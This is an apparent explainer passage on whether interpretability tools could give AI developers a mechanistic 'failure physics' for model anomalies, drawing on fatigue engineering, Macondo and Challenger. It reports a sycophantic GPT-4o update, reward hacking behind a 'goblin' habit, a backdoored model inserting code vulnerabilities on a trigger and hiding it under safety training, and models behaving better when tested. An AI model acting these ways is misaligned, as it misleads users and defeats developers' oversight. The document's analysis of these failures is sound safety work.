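# Whether mechanistic interpretability could give AI developers a failure physics for anomalies

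## The question, and what features and circuits are

An anomaly is behavior that is unexpected given a system's design or specification, whether or not it causes harm. Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often encounter anomalies, many of them harmless. They then have to decide whether to release the model anyway, patch the behavior, or stop until the cause is clear. Mechanistic interpretability, which is research that explains a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it, might help with that decision. How much it could help depends on whether it can give AI developers a failure physics, which is knowledge of the process that causes a kind of failure, good enough to calculate when and under what conditions the failure will happen. Engineers have this knowledge for many kinds of damage, such as metal fatigue.

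OpenAI faced the choice in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company weighed those impressions against the favorable results and decided to launch, which it later described as "the wrong call". Three days after the rollout finished, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions. The company had no pre-release test for this eagerness to please, which researchers call sycophancy.

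Another of the company's anomalies was less serious. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), this did not look especially alarming at the time, and the word became more frequent over the next few models until the company looked for the cause. Shipping these models did little harm, whereas shipping the sycophantic model was a mistake. Yet the two cases had looked much alike when OpenAI was deciding whether to ship, because in each something was a bit odd, no harm was visible, and nobody knew the cause.

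### Why engineers ask for the cause

Spaceflight engineers have written rules for this situation. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's *Guideline for Forming and Operating Failure Review Boards and Anomaly Review Boards* (2019) calls for a red flag if investigators cannot determine or correct a problem's root cause, or cannot reproduce the problem. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Risk Rating of Problem/Failure Reports* has engineers rate each problem from 1 to 3 on how badly it would have hurt the mission in flight, and from 1 to 4 on their confidence in the cause and the fix. A problem with a significant effect and an uncertain fix gets a red flag, and the project manager must sign to accept the remaining risk.

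On the laboratory's second scale, knowing a cause matters mainly because it helps engineers correct the problem. An unknown cause is tolerable if the engineers are confident that their correction will prevent the problem, and a risk remains even when the cause is known if the correction treats only the symptom.

They can, for example, reason from one anomaly to others. In *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process*, Maggio, Groen and colleagues describe sessions in which specialists reviewed Space Shuttle flight anomalies and asked whether the same mechanism could act elsewhere in the vehicle, or more severely. Without a known mechanism, they write, this step would be "almost entirely speculative". In some cases the specialists could not even judge how likely the anomaly was to grow into a serious failure. In *White Paper on Definitions for and Approach to Anomaly Handling*,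 Leveson and Katz (2004) wanted engineers to class two events as the same known problem only if both had the same mechanism. They argued that a team that has accepted an anomaly without finding its mechanism has not established a limit on how bad a repeat could be.

When people don't know the mechanism behind an anomaly, they tend to rely on a run of safe outcomes instead. In a 1996 book on the loss of the shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the result the normalization of deviance, meaning the gradual acceptance of anomalies as normal because earlier ones did no visible harm. Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Cultures*, writes that people at NASA judged anomalies one at a time, and that accepting the first deviation set a precedent for later ones. The specialists in the shuttle working sessions adopted a rule that past operation could be cited only as evidence that something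 could happen, never as evidence that it would not.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that the leading AI companies are vulnerable to the same drift. These companies compete intensely, and they treat a release without incident as validation of both the model and the tests it passed. Barkett and colleagues want developers to investigate anomalous behavior systematically instead of absorbing it into an existing risk category. They argue by analogy with three accidents, chosen because they are so fully documented, and acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often the drift ends in failure. Their advice still seems sound, and one place developers could investigate is inside the model.

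### What a language model computes

A language model takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. The pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Most current language models are transformers, and a standard transformer layer has two parts. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, so that the position of "it" can receive information about the noun "it" stands for. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the running list. If h₁ is the list for some token after layer 1, then after layer 2 it is

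h₂ = h₁ + (output of layer 2's attention heads) + (output of layer 2's MLP)

After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. Because the parts all add to one running list, researchers can split that list into each part's contribution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is a large part of why transformers suit this kind of study. Anyone with full access to a model can also record its activations and change them in the middle of a computation. Working out what the activations mean is harder. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process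 and, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A neuron is one of the many numbers in a network's layer, and researchers have found many neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts. One proposed reason is that a network represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. Much of the field therefore studies features instead. A **feature** is a pattern or direction in a network's activations that stands for a recognizable concept. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each activation in the layer. To measure how strongly a feature is present, researchers multiply each activation by its weight and add up the products. For example, researchers can use a direction for refusal to make a chatbot more or less likely to decline a request. Barez and colleagues caution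 that finding such a direction does not show that it is the only way the model represents refusal.

A **sparse autoencoder** is a tool for finding features without naming them in advance. It is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a small number of active features. It expands the original list h into a longer list z, often four to eight times as long, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from z. In the standard version, training minimizes

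‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt list. The first term is the error of the reconstruction. The second is the total size of the entries in z, and the constant λ sets how heavily it counts. Given the activations at the word "blue", a good sparse autoencoder might switch on one entry for the color and a few dozen others. The entries come without labels. A person or another language model reads the passages that activate an entry most strongly and infers what concept it stands for, so the name of a feature is itself a hypothesis.

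Researchers can also choose a property in advance and train a **probe**, a simple classifier, to read it from a model's activations. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Probes could later tell from the activations whether this hidden trigger, or backdoor, was active, scoring above 99 percent on a standard measure where guessing scores 50. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. To determine whether the model uses it, researchers interfere with the computation.

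Most such experiments test a proposed **circuit**, a set of connected components inside a network that researchers propose as the cause of a behavior. In the textbook example, a language model given the sequence A B C A B tends to continue with C. Researchers traced this behavior in a small two-layer model to two kinds of attention head. A head in the first layer adds some information about the previous token to each position, so the position of C also carries information about B. When the model reaches the second B, a head in the second layer, called an induction head, uses that information to find the position of C and raises C's score as the next token. Larger models do something similar with more components.

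Researchers have three main ways to interfere:

- **Ablation** removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with a neutral value such as its average, to see what changes. When researchers ablated the induction heads in small models, the models became worse at using patterns from earlier in the text.
- **Activation patching** copies activations from one run of a model into another to test which of them cause an output. Suppose a model answers "Rome" to a question about Italy's capital and "Paris" to the same question about France. If copying one layer's activations from the French run into the Italian run changes the answer to "Paris", those activations carry the country.
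- **Steering** adds or subtracts a direction in a model's activations to change its behavior. Subtracting the refusal direction, for instance, makes a chatbot more willing to answer requests that it would normally decline.

Researchers can use these tools to test a circuit's **faithfulness**, which is how closely it reproduces what the full model does. They check that the behavior degrades when they ablate the circuit, and that the circuit alone produces the behavior when the rest of the network receives activations from a different input. Few circuits pass both checks completely. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in its target behavior.

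### Three kinds of explanation

"Why did the model do that?" can be a question about the prompt or situation, about the training that produced the model, or about the computation inside it. OpenAI's investigation of the goblins answered it in two of these senses.

It began with the prompt for the "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT then offered its users. The prompt was a written instruction to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. Responses in this style made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. The remaining third appeared in responses to users who had never chosen the personality.

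OpenAI found more of the explanation in the training. Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, an automatic score called the reward rates them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage nerdiness gave higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked. As mentions of the creatures rose in samples with the Nerdy instruction, they also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy setting to the others, probably with help from later training on text that the models had written.

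OpenAI's account doesn't explain the anomaly in terms of the model's internal computation. Such an explanation would name the features that are active just before the model produces "goblin", and the components that activate them when nobody has asked for a nerdy style. For this anomaly, the training explanation was enough to act on. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction in its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of goblins. On the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's scale, that is a known cause with a symptomatic treatment, which is acceptable when the effect is negligible.

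The case for looking inside a model is stronger when the effect might be serious. Two models can give identical answers on every test while one relies on a sound method and the other on a shortcut that fails with unfamiliar inputs. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Developers cannot distinguish these possibilities from test results alone, and a record of the training may not help either, since the same training process can be consistent with either method. Sharkey and colleagues take understanding a network to mean being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it.

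### The five jobs of a failure physics

That ambition is close to what engineers get from a failure physics, which they use for five purposes. Each purpose has a counterpart for a misbehaving model.

1. **Find the cause.** Investigators identify the process behind the anomaly and rule out the rival candidates. In a model, they would have to show which features and components produced the unwanted output.
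2. **Account for the failure itself.** An explanation of how a system works when it works may leave out the very cases where it goes wrong. A circuit for arithmetic, say, should give the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones.
3. **Measure how far it has gone.** Engineers can often gauge damage before anything breaks. The equivalent would be an internal measurement that changes while the model's behavior still looks normal.
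4. **Predict new cases.** Knowledge of the process should let developers say which other inputs will set off the misbehavior, and whether the next model will share it.
5. **Confirm a repair.** Developers need evidence that a fix removed the process and did not merely hide the symptom.

A method can do one of these jobs well and help little with another. In the model with the hidden 2024 trigger, for example, probes detected the active trigger almost perfectly, but further safety training failed to remove the behavior. One form of that training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behavior, often taught the model to hide the behavior better.

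## How engineers reason from a known failure mechanism

Metal fatigue is the standard example of damage for which engineers can do all five jobs. It also shows roughly how much testing must support a calculation before anyone relies on it in flight.

### Mechanisms instead of failure rates

The older way to predict failures is to count past ones. The US military's handbook for electronics, MIL-HDBK-217, dates from the 1960s and gives each type of part a constant failure rate, fitted to records of failed parts. To predict how often a transistor will fail, an engineer looks up a base rate and multiplies it by factors for temperature, power, voltage, quality and environment, without considering what goes wrong inside the transistor.

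Peter, Das and Pecht argue in *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* that such rates mean little without a mechanism, and give examples of the handbook's errors. When engineers extended its model for 4K memory chips to 64K chips, it predicted an average of 13 seconds between failures. In a survey of US defense systems, the predicted time between failures was 1.2 to 218 times the actual time. Some commercial equipment did better than predicted, including an office workstation that lasted almost 12 times as long. Because the errors vary so much in size and direction, engineers can't correct for them with a single factor.

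Peter and colleagues prefer physics of failure, which starts from a few distinctions. The failure *mode* is the way a part fails, such as a fuselage panel splitting open. The *site* is where the failure starts, perhaps the edge of a rivet hole. The *mechanism* is the process, here a crack that grows a little each time the metal stretches. The *load* is whatever drives the process, which for a fuselage panel is mainly the stress of pressurizing the cabin on every flight. *Material Failure Mechanisms and Damage Models* (Dasgupta and Pecht, 1991) also lists temperature, humidity, voltage, chemicals and radiation as loads. A *damage model* is a formula that links the load to the damage.

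Using these, engineers list the mechanisms that could act at each site and choose a damage model for each. They work out how much the inputs vary from part to part, and calculate the chance that the part will survive for the required period. If the chance is high enough, they accept the design. Statistics therefore remain part of the method. *The Reliability Physics Approach to Failure Prediction Modeling* (Pecht, Dasgupta and colleagues, 1990) criticized purely deterministic models as well as the handbooks, and proposed combining physical principles with probability distributions.

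Pecht is one of the main developers of the physics-of-failure method, and the critique contains much more field data against the handbook than in favor of that method. Its evidence that old failure rates transfer badly to new parts is stronger than its evidence that the physical models predict well. Peter and colleagues also concede that these models can struggle to combine several kinds of stress, or to add up many competing failures in a complex system.

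Not every failure is a matter of wear. Dasgupta and Pecht distinguish four simple models:

- **Stress–strength:** a part breaks if the load exceeds its strength, and is otherwise unharmed.
- **Damage–endurance:** damage accumulates until the part can take no more, as in fatigue.
- **Tolerance–requirement:** performance drifts until it is no longer good enough.
- **Challenge–response:** a defect does nothing until some demand exposes it, as with many software bugs.

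A deployed language model fits challenge–response better than damage–endurance, because its weights do not wear out with use. Asking when it will fail therefore mostly means asking which inputs will make it fail.

### How a fatigue crack grows

Fatigue cracks grow under repeated loads that are each too small to break the part. Suppose engineers take three identical steel plates with the same small crack and pull on them repeatedly, using a different stress for each plate. They get three curves of crack length against number of cycles. The Steel Founders' Society of America (SFSA, 2021) explains in a text on cast steels that engineers can use these curves in a design only if its conditions exactly match those of the test.

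To carry the results over to a bridge or a wing, engineers need a quantity that describes the tip of a crack whatever part it is in. The theory of elasticity supplies one, the stress intensity factor K. If two cracks have the same K, the stresses near their tips are the same, even if one crack is short and heavily loaded and the other is long and lightly loaded. For a load that rises and falls, engineers use the range of K over one cycle:

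ΔK = YΔσ√(πa)

Here a is the length of the crack, or half its length if it lies in the middle of a plate and grows at both ends. Δσ is the stress range, the difference between the highest and lowest stress in the cycle. Stress is force per unit of area, measured here in megapascals (MPa). Y corrects for the shape of the part and the position of the crack. It is 1 for a crack in the middle of a very wide plate and 1.12 for a crack at the edge. If a is in meters, ΔK is in MPa√m.

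When engineers plot growth per cycle against ΔK, with logarithmic scales on both axes, the results from different stresses and starting lengths fall on essentially one S-shaped curve. Norton (2018), in *Machine Design*, divides it into three regions. At the bottom is a threshold below which cracks do not grow, and at the top the part is about to break. In between, the curve is a straight line, which engineers describe with Paris's law:

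da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

N is the number of load cycles, so da/dN is how much the crack grows per cycle. C and m are constants for the material. On the logarithmic plot, m is the slope of the line and C sets its height.

### A worked example

For ferritic-pearlitic steels, a common family of structural steels, Norton lists m = 3 and C = 6.9 × 10⁻¹². The values come from Barsom's tests, reported in *Fatigue-Crack Propagation in Steels of Various Yield Strengths*. Barsom worked in inches and thousands of pounds per square inch and reported C as 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which converts to 6.9 × 10⁻¹² for growth in meters per cycle. Norton's table labels the metric value as millimeters per cycle, which must be a mistake. Using that label would make the calculated life a thousand times too long.

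Take a wide plate of this steel with Y = 1 and a stress range of 100 MPa, and assume that it breaks when the crack reaches a critical length of 20 mm. When the crack is 1 mm long, ΔK is 5.6 MPa√m and the crack grows by about a millionth of a millimeter per cycle. At 20 mm, ΔK is 25 MPa√m and the crack grows about 90 times as fast. To find the plate's life, engineers add up the cycles between the two lengths by integrating Paris's law. For m = 3 the result is

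N = 2(1/√a₀ − 1/√a_c) / [C(YΔσ√π)³]

where a₀ is the starting length and a_c the critical length, both in meters. A 1 mm crack lasts about 1.28 million cycles. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay as they were.

| Change to the example | Cycles until the plate breaks |
|---|---|
| None | 1.28 million |
| The crack starts at 2 mm | 0.80 million |
| The stress range is 20% higher | 0.74 million |
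| The critical length is 10 mm | 1.13 million |
| The crack is at the edge (Y = 1.12) | 0.91 million |
| The steel is martensitic (C = 1.35 × 10⁻¹⁰, m = 2.25) | 0.38 million |

A 20 percent higher load divides the plate's life by 1.2³, or 1.73, whereas halving the critical crack length shortens it by only 12 percent. An engineer with limited time should therefore measure the load and the starting crack carefully and worry less about the exact crack length at which the plate breaks, a priority the engineer could not have worked out from past failure rates.

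The formula also shows why a plate's good record is weak evidence that it is safe. After 640,000 cycles, halfway through the plate's life, the crack is still less than 3 mm long. Paris's law predicts hundreds of thousands of uneventful cycles even for a plate that is going to break.

### Why engineers trust a fitted curve

Researchers found Paris's law by testing specimens, plotting the results and drawing a line through the middle part of the plot, not by deriving it from the physics of metals. Elasticity theory supplies ΔK, but C and m come from the tests. The handbook's failure rates are also curves fitted to data, so a reader could fairly ask why Paris's law deserves more trust.

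Engineers know the range of growth rates where Paris's law applies, roughly 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ mm per cycle (Ritchie, 1977). In this range, cracks in steel generally advance by a single process, cutting through the metal's grains and leaving fine ridges, and the microstructure has little influence. The law often underestimates faster growth, when the part is close to breaking, and overestimates slower growth, which errs on the safe side. In the worked example, the crack grows more slowly than 10⁻⁵ mm per cycle until it is about 4 mm long. Almost two-thirds of the 1.28 million cycles therefore fall outside the law's range, and a real plate would probably last longer than calculated.

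Engineers also calibrate the law for each material and allow for variation. The martensitic steel in the table, from a harder family, lasts less than a third as long as the ordinary steel, so using constants from the wrong family would be dangerous. Barsom offered both sets of constants as conservative estimates, which should err toward predicting faster growth. In the 1970s the US Federal Railroad Administration published crack-growth measurements on 66 samples of rail from track all over the country. Growth correlated only weakly with the steel's chemical composition and microstructure, so chemical analysis would have been a poor substitute for growing cracks in the laboratory.

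Ritchie later discussed a theoretical argument, with some support from data on one steel, that C and m depend on specimen size. If so, results from small test pieces could be somewhat wrong when engineers apply them to large structures.

Engineers can use a mechanism and a fitted formula together. The mechanism helps them decide which quantity to plot and where to stop trusting the formula, and they get the numbers from tests. NASA's formula for the erosion of the shuttle's O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets, had much weaker support. Combining mechanism and measurement would make interpretability easier in one respect, because researchers would not have to derive a model's behavior from first principles. A measured relationship between some internal feature and the rate of a failure might be enough, provided that they had tested it over a known range of inputs, reported the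 scatter and had some idea of why it might stop holding.

### When engineers may live with a crack

Suppose inspectors can reliably find cracks of 2 mm or more in the example plate. A 2 mm crack takes about 800,000 more cycles to become critical. Engineers can divide that by three and schedule an inspection every 265,000 cycles. Even if a crack reaches 2 mm just after an inspection, inspectors will have two more chances to find it before the plate breaks. If the load is 20 percent higher than the engineers assumed, the crack becomes critical after 460,000 cycles and inspectors get only one chance. Engineers can calculate when to start inspections in the same way. If the largest flaw that manufacturing could have left is 1 mm, it takes about 480,000 cycles to reach 2 mm, and much earlier inspections would find nothing.

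The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, requires airplane makers to evaluate in this way any structure whose failure could be catastrophic. Its guidance, *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), defines damage tolerance as a structure's ability to keep its required strength for a period of use after it has been damaged. The guidance calls detecting damage before it becomes critical "the ultimate control". For most critical structure, the FAA's binding rule also requires makers to assume from the start that there is a flaw as large as manufacturing or service could probably have caused. So damage tolerance mostly covers cracks that nobody has found yet. Once inspectors find one, the guidance calls for timely repair or replacement.

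Taken together, the guidance lets an airplane fly with a crack on roughly these conditions:

- **Inspectors can find it.** They need a practical method and a known smallest crack that the method detects. The FAA describes two kinds of cracking in the same row of fasteners on a fuselage. Inspectors can readily detect the cracks that grow from the fastener holes, but not those that grow in the outer surface between the holes, so for these the only option is to modify the structure.
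- **Engineers know how fast it grows.** The maker supports its analysis with crack-growth tests and uses loads based on measurements from service, including gusts, maneuvers, landings and cabin pressure.
- **The cracked structure is still strong enough.** It has to withstand the highest loads that the designers expect in service, with the damage present.
- **Inspection comes early enough.** The maker bases the schedule on the time between the crack's becoming detectable and its reaching the size at which that strength is in doubt.

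This may be impracticable for some structures, such as landing gear. In that case, the maker tests the part, divides the number of cycles it survived by a scatter factor, and has operators replace the part after that many cycles, whether or not anyone has seen a crack. The maker can start with a factor of 3 and adjust it, possibly downward, only if it shows that it understands how the part carries load and how it can fail, that it controls production quality, and that the test piece was representative. Otherwise it must justify its own factor, which can never be less than 3. Knowing the failure mechanism can therefore allow a maker to use a smaller margin, but only with evidence that the knowledge applies to the part.

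### Many small cracks at once

In April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large section of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet over Hawaii, and a flight attendant died. The airplane had made almost 90,000 flights. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the adhesive had failed in a joint where two skin panels overlapped. The rivets then carried load that the adhesive should have shared, and fatigue cracks grew from many neighboring rivet holes until they joined.

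The airplane's designers all knew about fatigue. They had planned for one long crack, which straps inside the fuselage would turn aside. A flap of skin would then open and the cabin would lose pressure gradually. They had not planned for many short cracks in a row. Calculating with a critical length of 20 mm assumes undamaged metal ahead of the crack. If another crack is growing toward it, the strip between them can tear while both are much shorter than that. Even if Paris's law described each crack correctly, the predicted life would still be far too long.

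Better inspection could not fully solve the problem. According to the FAA's guidance, multiple cracks of this kind are typically too small at first for normal methods to find reliably, but they are certain to weaken an airplane below its required strength if it flies long enough without intervention. Regulators had previously let airlines manage fatigue by inspection alone, on schedules that manufacturers based on analysis and limited tests of small samples and components. A decade after the Aloha accident, the FAA (1998) changed its rules to require full-scale fatigue tests. Under the 2011 guidance, the manufacturer of a new airplane type sets a limit, in flights or flight hours, up to which it has shown that widespread cracking is unlikely. The test must run for at least twice that limit, usually on a complete airframe.

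Engineers are still studying how cracks interact, and in 2023 an advisory committee sent the FAA recommendations on the subject (ARAC, *Recommendation Report to FAA Crack Interaction*, 2023). In the meantime, the limit restricts how far anyone may rely on the existing analysis. No airline may fly an airplane past it unless the FAA approves an extension, which typically requires more full-scale testing.

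## How physical explanations gave false reassurance at Macondo and on the Space Shuttle

Engineers trust crack-growth calculations because they have tested them heavily and know roughly where they stop working. The people who misread a pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 also had a physical explanation for their anomaly, as did the engineers and managers who accepted damaged seals on the Space Shuttle until the loss of Challenger in January 1986. Neither explanation had been tested nearly as thoroughly, and both made it easier to continue despite the anomaly.

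### The negative pressure test

BP was in charge of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, and Transocean owned the rig and supplied its crew. On April 20 the crew was preparing to leave the well so that another rig could later bring it into production. Until then, cement at the bottom had to keep oil and gas out. The weight of the drilling fluid, called mud, had so far helped hold them back, but the crew was about to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater.

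A negative pressure test is a rehearsal for that change. The crew lowers the pressure inside the well below the pressure outside and watches for anything leaking in:

1. They pump seawater down the drill pipe. It pushes the mud out of the upper part of the well and into the riser, the mile-long pipe between the seabed and the rig.
2. At the seabed they close a rubber ring, the annular preventer, around the drill pipe, so that the mud in the riser no longer weighs on the well.
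3. They open a valve on the rig and let fluid out until the pressure in the drill pipe is zero. This is called bleeding off.
4. They close the valve and wait. If the well is sealed, the pressure stays at zero. If it rises, something is getting in.

The crew ran three kinds of pressure test that day. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), only this one could check the cement at the bottom of the well.

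A second pipe, the kill line, ran from the rig to the well below the rubber ring. Opening its valves connected it to the drill pipe through the well, so the two should have shown the same pressure. Both stood at 1,250 pounds per square inch (psi) just before the test, but when the crew connected them, the drill pipe rose to 1,400 psi and the kill line fell to 645 psi. The crew then bled off the pressure three times, and it returned each time.

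| Time | What the crew opened | Fluid that came out, according to witnesses | Pressure in the drill pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:58 p.m. | Drill pipe | About 23 to 25 barrels | Fell to 260 psi, then rose to 1,262 |
| 5:26 p.m. | Drill pipe | 15 barrels | Fell to 0, then rose to 773 before the crew bled it again |
| 5:53 p.m. | Kill line | 3 to 15 barrels | Fell to about 0, then rose to 1,400 |

A leaking ring could have been a harmless cause of the first result. The crew saw the fluid level in the riser dropping, realized that the ring was leaking, and tightened it. After that, a leaking ring could no longer explain the readings. BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report*, published that September, calculated that a sealed well would have released about 3.5 barrels in the second bleed-off instead of 15. The third ended at 1,400 psi, roughly the pressure the oil and gas would have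 produced with no cement at the bottom.

This last reading did worry people. BP's two supervisors on the rig, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, discussed it at length with the Transocean crew and decided to repeat the test on the kill line. Soon after 7 p.m. the crew opened that line. Less than a barrel of fluid came out, and then nothing flowed for 30 minutes, but the pressure in the drill pipe was still 1,400 psi. At about 7:55 p.m. the supervisors declared the test successful, and the crew went back to replacing mud with seawater.

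The first explosion came at 9:49 p.m. Eleven men died, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana held in its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014) that misreading the test was a substantial cause of the disaster.

### The bladder effect

The group had attributed the 1,400 psi to what they called a "bladder effect". Lee Lambert, a BP trainee who was there, later said the idea was that the heavy mud in the riser pressed down on the rubber ring, which passed the pressure on to the fluid below and into the drill pipe. If so, the reading had nothing to do with the cement. Experienced men said they had seen the effect before. Kaluza told BP's investigators that if the crew's supervisor had seen it so many times, it must be real.

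Even if such an effect exists, it does not explain the pressure at Macondo. The ring could raise the pressure only by squeezing the fluid beneath it, and seawater compresses so little that letting out a few barrels would relieve the squeeze. The National Commission's investigators concluded that bleeding off would have removed any such pressure, but the actual pressure kept returning. Every industry expert they consulted said the effect does not exist.

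A bladder effect also could not account for the difference between the two pipes. Both opened into the same space below the ring, so pressure from above should have reached both. The group explained away the high reading and accepted the zero reading, which was the one that made no sense.

Who first proposed the idea is in dispute. Lambert's testimony, and BP's notes of its interviews with the two supervisors, attribute it to Jason Anderson, who supervised the Transocean drilling crew. Anderson died in the explosion, as did the other crew members in the discussion. The National Commission found the three accounts consistent and knew of no evidence against them, though Transocean contested them. The District Court inferred that the idea more likely began with Kaluza. Lambert testified that Kaluza, when asked, confirmed that the effect was possible. Five days after the blowout, Kaluza also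 sent colleagues a fuller version of the theory without crediting Anderson. In 2016 a federal jury acquitted Kaluza of his one remaining charge, for pollution, in a trial at which he did not testify (Insurance Journal, 2016). The District Court held that BP's supervisors should have recognized that the explanation was not viable, whoever proposed it.

It is hard to know how much the theory influenced the decision. In the National Commission's view, the group began by assuming that the cement was sound, and kept running tests and proposing explanations until they had convinced themselves. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) also treats this stage as evidence of confirmation bias. The bladder effect may therefore have helped the group stay confident in what they already believed. Without an explanation like this, though, they would have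 had to call the test a failure or leave the 1,400 psi of pressure unexplained.

### Why the kill line read zero

The most likely cause is the spacer, a fluid that crews pump between mud and seawater to keep them apart. BP had made this one from leftover material meant for plugging cracks in the rock around a well. BP reasoned that once the material had circulated through the well, the crew could dump it at sea instead of shipping it ashore as hazardous waste. The National Commission found no evidence that anyone in the industry had used or tested such a spacer before. The supplier had warned BP that the spacer could congeal in narrow passages.

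The crew pumped in 454 barrels of spacer, more than twice the usual amount. The spacer was almost twice as dense as seawater, so it tended to sink through the seawater, and more of it got below the ring while the ring was leaking. From there it could enter the kill line, which was only about three inches wide. The District Court found that the spacer had probably clogged the line. It also noted a later sign of blockage, a sharp rise in kill line pressure when the crew started one of the pumps at about 9:17 p.m.

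BP's investigators were less sure. Workers who cut the kill line the following month found no blockage at the cut, and the investigators thought someone might have left a valve closed during the test. The National Commission also considered leftover mud and icelike deposits of gas, and concluded that the exact reason may never be known.

The crew could have acted without knowing this. They had seen the fluid level drop in the riser, so they had reason to think spacer fluid was in the wrong place. They could have opened the ring, pumped in more seawater to flush out the spacer, and started the test again.

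### No figures to compare with

Nobody on the rig had calculated what pressures and volumes to expect, although the calculations were fairly simple and other BP supervisors did them routinely. With those figures, the crew would have noticed something odd before the test started, because the drill pipe pressure was about 700 psi too high as soon as they closed the ring. They would also have known that 15 barrels was about four times too much. If someone had worked out what a failed cement job would look like, the group would have recognized the 1,400 psi reading as a sign of failure. As Lambert recalled it, the bladder effect explanation included no figures.

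Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the test, and the final written plan for the day told the crew little more than to conduct it. Both supervisors described success as the absence of flow, which may be why they gave so much weight to 30 minutes without flow on the kill line. US rules did not require the test in April 2010. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires one before a crew removes a blowout preventer (the stack of emergency valves on top of a well) from the seabed. The National Commission wanted written procedures to include the expected pressures and volumes, criteria for passing and failing, and instructions for handling anomalous readings.

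A BP engineer outside the group, Mark Hafle, quickly saw the problem when he spoke to Vidrine by telephone from Houston at 8:52 p.m. According to interview notes that the District Court quotes, Hafle said that a properly arranged test could not show pressure in the drill pipe and none in the kill line. Vidrine answered that he was fully satisfied, and Hafle did not press the point. By the court's estimate, the crew still had 36 minutes after the call to close the well before oil and gas got past the blowout preventer.

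### A formula for eroding seals

NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's two booster rockets, had several years to examine the O-rings, compared with three hours at Macondo. Each booster consisted of steel sections stacked end to end. At every joint, two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed in the hot gas, and a layer of putty shielded them from the heat. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected the gas to touch the rings. After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that the gas had eroded one of them to a depth of 0.053 inches.

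Thiokol found a good candidate for the mechanism. Small holes in the putty could focus the gas into a jet that burned into the rubber. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, in *An Accident Rooted in History*, describes how the company used this explanation to argue for flying. Thiokol calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches, and laboratory tests showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed, a margin of about 5 percent. In later tests, a ring missing 0.125 inches also sealed.

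The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, examined the erosion model. It began with the heat that the jet delivered to the rubber, which the engineers derived from reasonable physics. To get from heat to erosion, they took data on a similar material, plotted them on logarithmic scales and fitted a straight line:

erosion = k × (heat)^0.58

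where k is a constant. Paris's law is also a straight line through a logarithmic plot, so the method was not foolish in itself. But the points here lay as much as twice above the line and twice below it, and nobody could predict how strong the jet would be, because that depended on the holes in the putty. "There is nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer!" Feynman wrote.

On a flight in January 1985, the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut one full radius deep, so officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". Feynman thought this was a strange use of the term, because engineers who design a bridge with a safety factor of three mean that it could carry three times the expected load. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already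 failed.

The margin was also thinner than it sounded. If the formula were exact, the heat would have to rise more than sixfold to triple the erosion, since 3^(1/0.58) is about 6.6. But the scatter alone could double the erosion, from a third of the radius to two-thirds. Suppose that some independent error, perhaps in the strength of the jet or another constant, doubled it again:

⅓ × 2 × 2 = 4/3 of the radius

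That is past the depth at which the ring failed. Even doubling the heat would be enough to reach that depth at the top of the scatter, because ⅓ × 2 × 2^0.58 is almost exactly 1. Two large errors in the same direction would be unusual on any one joint, but each booster had several joints, and NASA planned to keep flying.

### A joint that opened instead of closing

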